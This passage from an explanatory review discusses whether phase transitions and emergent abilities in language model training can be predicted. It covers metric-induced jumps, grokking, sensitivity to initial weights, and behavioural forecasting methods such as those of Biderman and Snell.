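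The timing of the phases, unlike their order, varied between models. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. The number of training tokens explained the timing no better than the number of steps. The order can therefore be used to predict which phase comes next, but not when it will start.

It also reveals little about the abilities people most want to forecast. At their peak, the three word statistics explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. The fit then declined, most of all in the largest Pythia models, as those models began to outperform smaller ones on standard tests.

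### Whether the jumps are real

Some jumps may not need predicting, because the scoring rule creates them. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right independently with the same probability, and the score counts only fully correct answers. The score can then rise sharply even if that probability rises gradually.

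| Chance of getting each token right | Share of answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

When a model improves steadily but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply, the log probability of the correct answer is already a good progress measure, and no one has to look inside the model.

Grokking does not fit this explanation, because the test loss gives partial credit and still falls suddenly after a long plateau. Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of score explains some reported jumps, but they cite later studies that found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. They also describe research by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who grouped examples whose losses change together and found that some groups correspond to concepts the model learned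 abruptly, with no unusual change in the total loss. This can happen when a model learns many separate skills at different times, because the sum of many small steps looks smooth.

Internal measures do not always show whether a jump is real. In the addition network and in induction heads, gradual changes inside the model produced a sharp change in performance. A sudden change in behaviour can therefore be real, meaning that a continuous score also shows it, even if the parts that cause it change gradually. Early warning is possible in such cases.

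The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the debate over scores misses how such abilities arise, which Havlík attributes to interactions among very many non-linear units. This does not tell us which jumps to expect, but Havlík also cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the trained network as much as choosing all the starting weights afresh. Exact times may therefore be unpredictable even if the order of events is predictable. In the SCAN runs, for example, three seeds at one learning rate generalised at steps 1,800, 4,000 and 16,000. A realistic forecast would give a range of times with a probability.

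### Forecasts made in advance

In their survey, Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers have matched changes in the learning coefficient to known transitions only after training, and that no one has shown it can predict a transition beforehand. No such demonstration seems to have appeared since. Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of nearly all early-warning evidence from inside models.

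Forecasts based on behaviour have made more progress. Barez and colleagues describe 2023 work by Biderman and colleagues, who tried to predict, before fully training a large model, whether it would memorise a particular text. They made baseline forecasts from smaller models and from early checkpoints of the same run. They argued that such forecasts should above all avoid misses, because a missed text means training a full model that leaks it, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. The balance could be different for another application, since people would soon stop using an alarm that repeatedly halted an expensive training run for no reason.

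Snell and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to predict abilities that small models do not show yet. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in even weaker ones. The researchers measured this shift in small models and extrapolated to the case without fine-tuning. The resulting law predicted whether an ability would have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much compute. The method requires no knowledge of the mechanism behind the ability, but someone still has to name the ability and collect examples of it.
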